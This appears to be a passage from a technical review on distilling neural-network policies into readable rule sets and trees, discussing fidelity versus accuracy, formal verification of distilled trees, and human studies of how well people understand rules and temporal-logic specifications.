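Shahrzad and colleagues suggested that EVOTER could produce a "rule-set twin" of an existing network. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, carried this out. They train a network on the data, replace the original answers with the network's outputs, and evolve rule sets to reproduce those outputs. The accuracy objective is

agreement = (1/N) × Σ [rules(x_i) = network(x_i)]

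where the bracket counts as 1 if the rules and the network give the same answer for case i, and 0 if they don't. This is the fidelity of the rules on the N cases used in the search.

The second objective is conciseness, measured as the negative of the total number of conditions. For example, a set of three rules with two, one and four conditions scores −7. The search returns a Pareto front of rule sets with different trade-offs between agreement and size.

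Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets, evolving 100 rule sets for 200 generations. From each run they took the rule set with the highest accuracy on ordinary cases. The table gives the number of conditions with and without the conciseness objective, averaged over three ways of splitting the data. The EVOTER figures are for rules evolved on the original data instead of the network's outputs.

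| Task | NeuroRule, accuracy only | NeuroRule, with conciseness | EVOTER, accuracy only | EVOTER, with conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 59 | 2.0 | 84 | 3.3 |
| Heart disease | 108 | 6.2 | 87 | 7.9 |
| Diabetes | 134 | 9.9 | 170 | 8.5 |

On the individual splits, the conciseness objective made NeuroRule's rule sets between 7 and 39 times smaller with little change in how often they gave the right diagnosis, so most of the original conditions were evidently unnecessary. Even with this objective, NeuroRule's sets were larger than EVOTER's in three of the nine comparisons, although Kodavanti and colleagues write that NeuroRule consistently produces smaller sets.

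Rules with few conditions aren't always easy to follow. "Age over 65" and "0.11 × v³ < 0.87 × θ" each count as one condition. NeuroRule also adds up the weights of all the rules that apply and picks the answer with the highest total. If one rule gives an answer a weight of 0.5 and two others give a different answer 0.3 each, NeuroRule picks the second answer, with a total of 0.6. A reader therefore can't rely on any single rule without checking which others apply.

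The three tasks are also easier to summarize than most policies because they involve a yes-or-no diagnosis. For breast cancer, an average of two conditions was enough. A policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations, as the AI Clinician does, would probably need many more. For sequential decisions, NeuroRule would also need something like VIPER's extra steps, because it compares the rules with the network only on a fixed set of cases.

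If the original data are unavailable, NeuroRule can generate random inputs, with each feature within its normal range, and record the network's outputs. Random inputs cover rare situations more evenly than real records do, which helps in finding strange behaviour. But they also include combinations of features that no real patient has, and rules that reproduce the network's outputs for these combinations may describe its behaviour on real patients less accurately.

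### What rules cost in performance

Shahrzad and colleagues compared evolved rule sets with evolved networks on two medical tasks. In the first, on heart failure, the average predicted death rate over ten runs of each method was 10.8% for the rules and 10.7% for the networks. They conclude that explainability brought practically no loss of performance on this task.

This comparison shows only that rules and networks can score about equally well on this particular surrogate, and it provides little evidence about treating patients. The surrogate predicted deaths weakly, with a Matthews correlation of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two "interventions" the policies could choose between were ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. Doctors measure these values but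 cannot prescribe them, and the surrogate's link between them and deaths is only a correlation.

On the diabetes task, the networks did better than the rules on both objectives. The differences were small but statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0012 for readmissions and 0.033 for where patients went after their stay. Shahrzad and colleagues describe the differences as barely significant, which fits the second result but not the first.

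Turning a network into a tree loses more performance in tasks that need finely adjusted movements. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees performed about as well as their networks, and one did much better. But a tree for a running robot earned 44% less reward than its network, and one for a walking robot earned 54% less. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves was too low for these tasks, although 1,024 leaves is already far more than a person can read. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) describes the same weakness in VIPER, whose trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the network they imitate. It proposes using neural networks to train a tree directly instead of copying a finished network.

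Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, runs the policy again and accepts the cut if the average reward stays above a set limit. For cart-pole, they could reduce a tree from eight leaves to six without any loss. The results for landing a spacecraft were more erratic:

| Leaves | Share of the network's reward |
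|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 126 | 62% |
| 32 | 78% |
| 29 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves may not be better than the one with 126, because rewards varied widely between runs. Standard deviations were about 90 to 150 points, around averages of 160 to 240. Someone who prunes a tree in many small steps and keeps the version with the best score is likely to overestimate how well that version performs, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

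Removing rarely visited nodes is also risky for a policy that must handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic note that some of these nodes are crucial, so they check the average reward after each cut. But an average hides rare disasters. Pruning could remove a branch that prevents one and leave a simpler policy that looks just as good.

### Continuous actions

Most of these methods choose from a short list of actions. But a policy that decides how hard to push, or what percentage of a cell to turn into forest, chooses from a continuous range. An ordinary tree gives only one fixed value per leaf, so it needs many leaves to make smooth adjustments.

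*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in two ways. Each leaf contains a simple formula for the action instead of a fixed value, and each test can use a weighted sum of several features. Trees with such tests are called oblique, because their boundaries can run diagonally through the data. The method then merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both nearly as well as two separate formulas, and it repeatedly adds states that the rules reach to the training data, as VIPER does.

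For a version of the car in the valley with continuous acceleration, this produced just two rules, which performed as well as the network:

- In one region, acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4.
- Everywhere else, acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The formulas are easy to read, but defining the region takes three further tests, some of which combine position and speed. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules performed about as well as or better than those from three other rule-learning methods, and were usually smaller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models, rather than people, rate how understandable the rules were.

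They also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the networks. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a good response to a pole falling left should mirror a good response to one falling right. The researchers mirrored some of the extracted rules and let them override the network in the corresponding states. If performance improved, the network had been handling one side worse than the other. On a double-pendulum task, performance improved 38% of the time, by at most 5%. This use of the rules is fairly safe even if they describe the network imperfectly, because the researchers test each suspected weakness in the task itself.

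### Programs written by language models

A policy can also be ordinary computer code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, evolves programs that engineers can read. Language models propose changes, and an automatic test scores each new version.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take new jobs, even if half its processors are idle. The formula rates how well a job fits a machine, based on the processor capacity and memory that the job needs and the machine has free. The developers tested it in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced it across its data centres, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused.

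The developers chose this formula over a policy from deep reinforcement learning. They reported that it performed better and that code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which matters in a system the whole company depends on. If jobs pile up on the wrong machines, an engineer can put the numbers into the formula and see which term is responsible. The task suits this approach unusually well because a few quantities describe each decision. But a language model can also write a program of several hundred lines, and reviewing that could be as much work as reading a large decision tree.

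## Do the rules say what the network does?

Rules distilled from a network describe it well only if they recommend what it recommends. Fidelity measures this as the share of cases in which both choose the same action. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the right answer, such as the correct diagnosis. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review, draws the same distinction. For most policies, nobody has a list of right answers, so Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, replaces accuracy with performance, the average result when the rules make the decisions.

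### High on one measure, low on another

Suppose a network diagnoses 100 patients and gets 60 right. Rules that match 98 of its answers have a fidelity of 98% but an accuracy of at most 62%. Now suppose the network and the rules each get 90 patients right but make their mistakes on different patients. They disagree on 20 patients, so the rules have an accuracy of 90% but a fidelity of only 80%.

Performance can also be high when fidelity is low. In the grid of 400 cells with its goal in the top right corner, the network goes up to the top row and then right, while the rules go right to the last column and then up. Both take the same number of steps from any starting cell, but they choose the same action in only 38 of the 399 cells outside the goal.

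Bewley and co-workers trained decision trees to imitate car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies in over 99.9% of new cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares a network with two imitations of it in a simulated epidemic, where the task is to choose the order in which cities start vaccinating. The paper's own imitation, a tree of likely future actions, scored 1.6% worse than the network. A simpler imitation, made with a popular method called LIME, scored 23% worse. These scores measure performance in the simulation, not how closely each imitation matched the network's choices. The network also still chose among the actions the tree allowed, which helped the tree's score.

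A fidelity score also depends on which cases it covers. Suppose a network recommends converting 5% of land cells to forest and leaving the rest alone. The rule "leave every cell alone" has a fidelity of 95%, but it omits every conversion, and those are the recommendations a reviewer would want to check. Scoring each action separately would reveal this, because the rule would score 100% for leaving cells alone and 0% for converting them.

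Bewley notes that when decisions affect later states, the score will differ between states the network reaches and states the rules reach. The network's own states are the natural choice for describing a network that people will use. VIPER's extra training on states that only the trees reach helps if a tree will replace the network, but the tree may use branches for situations the network never gets into.

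### From single steps to whole runs

If the rules match the network in 99% of states and disagreements occur independently, the chance that a 100-step run contains no disagreement is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So 63% of runs contain at least one. Raising fidelity to 99.9% would cut that share to about 10%.

In practice, disagreements tend to cluster, because the state changes little from one step to the next. Suppose that after each disagreement there is a 90% chance of another at the next step, so that they come in groups of ten on average. With fidelity still at 99%, about 90% of runs now contain no disagreement. If the pattern is unknown, the share of runs without a disagreement could be anything from 0% to 99%, because an average of one disagreement per run could mean that every run has exactly one or that 1% of runs have 100 each.

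The rules and the network take the same actions until their first disagreement, so these shares are the same whichever of them is in control. After that, a run controlled by the network continues through its usual states, and the rules have misdescribed one step. A run controlled by the rules may instead enter states where they match the network much less often.

### A limit on fidelity from accuracy alone

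Two accuracy figures can show that fidelity is low even if nobody has measured it. Let p be the share of cases in which only the rules are right, and q the share in which only the network is right. Cases where both are right, or both wrong, affect the two accuracies equally, so

rules' accuracy − network's accuracy = p − q

The rules and the network disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so if their accuracies on the same cases differ by d, they disagree on at least a share d of those cases. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

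The NeuroRule study allows this calculation. Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks on patients with mid-range measurements, then tested the networks and the distilled rules on similar patients and on patients with more extreme measurements. The table shows the results for extreme values when the middle 80% of the data was available for training. The last column gives the limits calculated from the two accuracies.

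| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 75.9% | 90.9% | 15.0% to 33.2% |
| Heart disease | 77.7% | 82.9% | 5.2% to 39.4% |
| Diabetes | 69.2% | 70.0% | 0.8% to 60.8% |

The accuracies are averages over ten runs, so the limits apply to the average disagreement. For breast cancer, the rules and the network disagree on at least 15% of the extreme cases. The network was right on every ordinary case, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% on those cases is also their fidelity (how often they agree with the network), assuming both faced the same test cases. Fidelity therefore drops from about 95% to at most 85% outside the training range. For diabetes, the limits are so wide that we can infer almost nothing from the nearly equal accuracies about whether the rules describe the network. Kodavanti and colleagues report only accuracy, so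 the actual disagreement within these limits is unknown.

### When the rules are better than the network

The rules did better than the network on extreme cases in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three tasks and three sizes of training range. Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a strength because the rules seem to capture general principles. It is a strength if the rules replace the network, but a serious weakness if hospitals keep using the network. The network misdiagnosed 24.1% of the extreme breast-cancer cases, and the rules gave the right answer in at least 62% of those. A doctor who read the rules to learn how the network handles unusual tumours would think the network much more reliable than it is.

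Bewley calls rules that generalize better than the network "an actively bad result" when the purpose is to understand the network. The argument comes from a 2004 paper by Zhou, who held that researchers must choose between fidelity (matching the network) and accuracy (matching the truth), because rules can't do both where the network is wrong. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), studies that extract rules from large collections of trees compare methods by how well they predict and neglect fidelity.

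Whether the breast-cancer rules are a better model to deploy than the network depends on how many patients are extreme cases. The rules are 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the network on ordinary cases and 15 points more accurate on extreme ones. If a fifth of patients are extreme cases, the network is right 95.2% of the time overall and the rules 93.9%. The rules become more accurate overall once extreme cases exceed about 26% of patients.

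A hospital could also run both the network and the rules, and have a doctor review every disagreement. On the extreme cases, this would catch at least 62% of the network's mistakes, and the network would be wrong in at least 73% of the disagreements. On the ordinary cases, every disagreement would be a false alarm, because the network made no mistakes there. So rules that describe a network badly can still be a useful second opinion, at least for diagnoses. For a policy, a disagreement may not indicate a mistake, because two different actions may both be good.

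The rules that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved from random inputs were less accurate. For breast cancer with the 80% range, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.7% on ordinary cases and from 90.9% to 86.7% on extreme ones. They suggest that the network is inaccurate where it had little training data and that the rules now copy its errors. If so, part of the lost accuracy helps anyone trying to find the network's faults. But the network was always right on ordinary cases, so the less accurate rules also matched it less often there.

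### What a proof about a tree establishes

A proof that a distilled tree never takes a forbidden action applies to the network only in states where the two agree, and a fidelity score doesn't identify those states in advance. The score does give a worst-case limit. If the network fails in a run where the tree would have succeeded, they must have disagreed at some step. So for a run of H steps with an average share ε of disagreements,

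network's failure rate ≤ tree's failure rate + H × ε

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) derive this limit for simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. They distilled each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 internal nodes, each a single test. With five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out cases. Much of this agreement depended on 50 hand-designed features, since trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%.

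A verification program then checked 18 properties, and 16 met their requirements, including all five safety properties. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two failures concerned performance and teamwork. The drones captured all the targets within 200 steps in 43.8% of runs, below the required 50%, and divided up their roles in 68.8%, below the required 75%.

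The worst-case limit is useless for the networks, because with 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement it adds 4.2 to a probability that can't exceed 1. To guarantee that the networks' collision rate is below 1%, the trees would have to match them in 99.9965% of steps. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 86,000 independent test cases with no mismatches.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks in 10,000 runs. The collision rate was 0.2%, and the results for the three safety properties they report were within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated values. The rate of capturing all the targets differed by 4.4 points. They explain this contrast by where the disagreements occur, since 68% were in crowded areas but only 7% were in states where another drone was close enough for a collision to be likely. This is decent evidence that the networks are safe in this simulated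 task, but it comes from testing and would support the same conclusion without the trees.

Even the calculation for the trees is not a strict proof. The model assumes that a drone sometimes deviates at random from its tree's rules, and it represents the other drones with statistics from 1,000 earlier runs. Farooq and Iqbal say they verified "a probabilistic abstraction", not the networks. Their results also assume that the drones start at random positions, so drones taking off in a cluster could be less safe.

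A proof about a tree can also cover too short a period. VIPER's developers proved their cart-pole trees correct for the first ten steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) distilled 21 new trees with VIPER and tried to verify that each keeps the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. It could not verify any of them, and for 20 it found starting positions that lead to failure. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 random starts would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. Yet this tree and the five other high-scoring policies examined in the paper all passed the ten-step proof.

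As with the Pong tree, the original networks may not share these failures. This is easy to check because each failure comes with a starting position that anyone can try on the network. If the network also fails there, the fault is real, even if the tree is a poor match for the network overall. A successful proof about the tree provides no comparable test of the network.

### The same answers for different reasons

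Rules can match a network on every available case and still misrepresent how it decides. Suppose a network prescribes a drug to everyone in ward A, and in the records ward A contains all the severe patients and nobody else. The rule "if the illness is severe, give the drug" has a fidelity of 100%, and a doctor would approve it. But if the hospital later moves some mild cases into ward A, the network will prescribe them the drug too.

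Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that misleading explanations can still match a classifier's answers closely, and tested their effect on people. They built a classifier that used race and gender, among other features, to label defendants as risky or not risky for bail decisions. The classifier was a set of readable rules, so experts could judge it directly. The researchers then adapted a rule-extraction method to produce an explanation that left out race and gender and favoured features people consider relevant, such as earlier time in jail, while still giving nearly the same answers as the classifier. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules.

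The researchers set out to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary distillation has this effect. But the method they adapted already searches for short rules with high fidelity, and many rule sets may meet both criteria. Someone who chooses the most sensible-looking set, even with good intentions, could end up with similarly misleading rules.

One safeguard is to test the rules on cases that break the usual correlations, such as a mild patient in ward A. NeuroRule's random inputs would do this automatically. A second safeguard is to compare how much the network and the rules each depend on every feature, although *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* describes this internal kind of fidelity as hard to assess.

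### The case for deploying the readable model

If explanations are this unreliable, one could stop explaining networks and use readable models in their place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for this:

1. Where the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.
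2. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, the opaque model would be unnecessary.
3. Even where the answers match, the explanation may rely on different features.
4. People who use an opaque model with an explanation therefore have two models to check, and they can't be sure that either deserves trust.
5. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

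Rudin concludes that for some high-stakes decisions, governments should consider banning opaque models whenever a readable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The claim about accuracy matters most, and Rudin's main example for it is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

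These examples concern predictions, and the evidence for policies is more mixed. Rules nearly matched networks on some medical tasks, but the tree distilled for a walking robot earned less than half the reward of its network. Rudin accepts that some applications may need an opaque model but had not come across a high-stakes application that did. For land use, nobody will know whether rules can match the network until someone evolves them and compares the two, as the milder proposal would require.

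*NN2Rules* (2022) is a counterexample to the claim that explanations can't be exact. Its method breaks a network down completely into a list of rules, with 100% fidelity by design. Rudin could answer that one should then deploy the list. But a complete list can be too long to read, and the paper's shorter, easier version no longer matches the network everywhere. A more defensible claim is that explanations short enough to read are usually inexact.

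An inexact explanation can still be useful. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one can't trust any of them. But for a decision already in front of the user, software can run both the model and its explanation and show whether they agree, so the user knows when to ignore the explanation. This is a good reply about the answers, but it doesn't show that the reasons match, and it is less help to someone who has to approve a policy before the future cases are known.

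Rudin also responds to practical objections to readable models. They take more computing and expertise to build, but she considers this burden small compared with the harm from a bad decision. She argues that a well-designed readable model might find the same subtle patterns that some people value opaque models for finding. Others fear that people will game a system they can read. In her view, a well-designed system rewards only real improvements, so people could raise their credit scores, for example, only by becoming more creditworthy. She regards profit as the hardest obstacle, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not from three published rules. She suggests paying developers a lump sum instead.

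The argument for deploying the rules instead of the network is convincing when the rules perform as well and people can follow them. The rules then no longer need to match the network, but deploying them doesn't correct errors in the surrogate or the objectives. EVOTER's diabetes policy already consists of rules, but that doesn't make its predicted success rate of 99% more believable.

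## Can people tell from the rules what the policy will do?

For checking a policy, the readability of a rule set is how well a person can work out from it what the policy will do. Someone can read every condition and still not understand the rules, so researchers have to measure readability by asking people questions with known answers and counting how many they get right.

How well people do depends heavily on what they are asked to do. The easiest task is usually forward simulation, in which someone sees a case and predicts the action. In counterfactual simulation, they look for a change to the case that would lead to a different action. People who approve a policy for use have to do validation, which is more demanding because they must judge whether the behaviour is acceptable in every case, including cases they have not been shown.

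### Counting rules and conditions

Developers of rule-learning methods often report the size of their rule sets instead. For example, *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) gives an average of 10.4 rules with 2.28 conditions each as evidence of interpretability. Shahrzad and colleagues acknowledge that human understanding is hard to quantify. In its place they use the number of conditions and standard statistical scores, such as the Akaike information criterion:

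AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, which for EVOTER means conditions, and L measures how well the model fits the data. Lower scores are better. EVOTER scored 83 and a decision tree scored 100 on identifying iris species. From this and similar comparisons, Shahrzad and colleagues conclude that EVOTER is significantly more explainable, but the scores don't measure whether people can follow either model.

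Size is a poor guide to how easy a small rule set is to understand, though it clearly matters for trees with thousands of nodes. One of EVOTER's rule sets predicts whether an intensive-care patient's blood pressure will be low, normal or high. It has 16 rules and a default, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Rule 3 predicts low pressure whenever the current average is below 72.75. Rules 12 and 16 also predict low pressure, but each requires that same condition plus another, so neither can ever take effect. Rule 7 is redundant in the same way, so the set is simpler than its length suggests.

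Other rules in the set are harder to understand than they look. Rule 10 predicts high pressure if the pressure varies little, which makes sense once the reader knows that rule 6 has already dealt with every patient whose current average is below 97.53. Shahrzad and colleagues report that emergency physicians found the rules meaningful, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the physicians could have predicted what the rules would do for a given patient.

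*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) argues that rule sets are more interpretable than decision trees because a tree often has to be deeper to express the same policy. The point about compactness is sound, but people may not understand the shorter version better.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can understand rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. None of the 25 tested this claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

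### Short rules and simple questions

People usually answer correctly when the rules are very short and the question is easy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed people financial prediction rules in four forms and asked how a stated condition would affect the prediction. For every form, between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct, so the forms differed mainly in how easy people found them and which they preferred. Finance and risk specialists chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and points-based forms in 29%, compared with 18% and 72% for AI researchers. Developers who choose the form they find clearest may therefore choose one that doesn't suit the people who have to use it.

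Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, set harder tasks. They had 340 people predict a neural network's output from six features, or change one feature to alter the output, in 27,600 trials altogether. They gave participants a decision tree, a list of weights to multiply the features by, or both to help. The weights helped most with judging wine quality, where the features have roughly additive effects, and the tree helped most with classifying mushrooms, where the effects aren't additive. Earlier studies disagreed about which form is better, and this result suggests that the answer depends on the task.

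People also did worse at changing the output than at predicting it. When they had to remember the tree instead of looking at it, their predictions became significantly less accurate. This did not happen with the weights. An official who studies a policy's rules once and then supervises it from memory may understand it less well than a test with the rules on the screen would suggest.

Asking people to describe the policy is not a reliable substitute for testing their predictions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations of varying correctness to learn how an AI classified time series, such as a signal with peaks and troughs. Among participants who then stated a wrong decision rule, success at predicting the AI's output ranged from very poor to very good. This may be partly because the AI's rule is hard to put into a few sentences.

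### Will every permitted plan win?

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, directly tested whether people can validate a specification. They showed 62 participants the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification of how the blue team's robots may move. A specification is valid if every plan that satisfies it wins the game. To win, a blue robot must reach the flag and bring it home without getting caught by the red robots, which stand still.

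The specifications used signal temporal logic, or STL. It has an operator G for conditions that must hold throughout a period and an operator F for conditions that must hold at some point in it. A simple made-up example is

G[0,30](distance to red > 1) and F[0,30](at the flag)

This means that the robot stays more than one square from any red robot for 30 steps and reaches the flag at some point. The specification is invalid, although it sounds sensible, because a robot could satisfy it by reaching the flag and staying there. To see this, the reader has to think of a plan that obeys the specification and still fails.

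Each participant judged 30 cases as valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification, or invalid because some permitted plans lose. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. They may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a review of a real policy, this habit would lead people to miss faults, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms.

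Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores. Complexity had no significant effect either, although accuracy was slightly lower for the more complex specifications, and the specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

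Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include temporal logic, tended to score only a little higher (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew these methods well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were only slightly more confident in their correct answers. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been almost no help in deciding which judgements to trust.

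In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game. This time there were only two answers, valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

One group only had to answer whether the specification was valid. The other two first had to draw example routes for the robot, either three that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". Software told one of these two groups whether each route satisfied the specification.

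| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With about 13 to 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A rough 95% interval for the effect of drawing with feedback runs from −6 to +16 percentage points. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up, which probably raised the averages.

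Overall accuracy of 65% in the second experiment is not clearly better than 45% in the first, because guessing was easier in the second. If people knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, they knew about 18% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The second experiment also used different, longer specifications. In that experiment, neither expertise nor the specification's validity had a significant effect on accuracy, but only seven participants rated their knowledge of formal methods above the middle of the scale. Confidence again did not reliably indicate who was right.

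The routes people drew may explain why drawing didn't help much. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes, but three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. One participant took a better approach and imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them and show them to the reviewer.

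Neither team claims that these percentages apply to real robots. The games were abstract, most participants were new to the task, and the second experiment lasted a single session. Siu and colleagues reject the assumption that formal logic is inherently readable, but they allow that it could help people if researchers designed better ways to present it.

The results apply only partly to decision policies. A specification permits many plans, whereas a rule set normally gives one action for each situation, so predicting a single decision should be easier. But a reviewer who has to approve the whole rule set also needs to find any situations in which it does something unacceptable, and the participants did badly at that kind of search.

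### A clear model and its large mistakes

People may be able to predict a model's output and still not notice that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw these fixed numbers or saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so any differences in participants' responses had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

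In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw all the numbers of the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no numbers, so showing more of a model can make it harder to predict.

The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, it adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms, and its prediction is much too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who had not seen the formula. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

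Two further experiments suggest why seeing the formula was a disadvantage. In one, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the other, participants saw a note that certain flats were unusual, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers overloaded people, so they overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

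The participants were not property experts, and the study tested a price formula rather than a policy. Still, the remedies would be easy to try with decision rules. Reviewers could write down what they would do in a case before seeing the policy's action, and software could flag unusual cases.

### Summaries by language models

If rules are hard to read, a language model could turn them into ordinary prose. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled a policy into a decision tree. They gave a language model the path through the tree that led to a particular action, and the model wrote an explanation. The policy controlled simulated rescue workers, who search rooms, clear rubble and treat victims.

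In one study, 29 people watched a worker's moves and predicted the next one, first without help and then with an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with a language model's explanation as with the same path written out in a fixed template. For someone who gets 30% right with the template, that would mean about 89%. The odds were four times as high with the language model's explanation as with no explanation, and the study found no significant difference between the language model's explanations and a human expert's.

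Together, these ratios suggest that the literal rules left people worse off than no explanation at all, although this was not a planned comparison. With only 29 participants, the exact ratios are uncertain, but there appears to be a large gap between seeing the rules and being able to use them.

The language models that write the summaries sometimes add false statements, and the participants could not tell which explanations contained them. These errors had little effect on how well people predicted the next move, so a participant could do well on the test and still believe something false about the policy.

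Participants' preferences again did not reliably indicate which explanations helped them. They predicted what the policy would do far better with explanations based on the tree than with explanations based only on examples of its behaviour, but they did not clearly prefer the tree-based ones. In interviews, some said they had liked explanations that did not fit the worker's strategy because these could have been true of some other policy.

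### A plain-English version of the diabetes rules

Human translators can also introduce errors. Shahrzad and colleagues published the rules of the diabetes policy that the surrogate predicted would succeed 99% of the time, with a domain expert's plain-English translation. Most of the printed conditions do not match the translation, even though the policy is very simple by the usual counts, with six rules, 13 conditions and a default. The expert judged the policy to be a meaningful treatment policy.

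The check below assumes, as Shahrzad and colleagues state, that the features take only two values. A feature is 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if it isn't. Three of the rules have a single condition of the same type:

- Rule 2 (glyburide): aged 60–70 ≥ 1.2 × aged 10–20
- Rule 4 (pioglitazone): sent by a court ≥ 1.045 × circulatory diagnosis
- Rule 5 (tolazamide): aged 80–90 ≥ 2.29 × newborn admission

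One truth table covers all three:

| Left feature | Right feature | Rule 2 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 ≥ 1.2 | 0 ≥ 1.045 | 0 ≥ 2.29 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 ≥ 1.2 | 1 ≥ 1.045 | 1 ≥ 2.29 | No |

The left feature makes no difference. Because the multiplier is greater than 1, each rule applies exactly when the right feature is 0. (For rules 2 and 5 the last row can't occur, since nobody belongs to two age groups at once.)

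| Rule | Who meets the printed condition | Who meets the expert's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Everyone except ages 10 to 20 | Everyone except ages 60 to 70 |
| 4 | Patients without a circulatory diagnosis | Patients with a circulatory diagnosis |
| 5 | Everyone except newborns | Newborns |

So rules 4 and 5 mean the opposite of their translations, and rule 2 leaves out a different age group.

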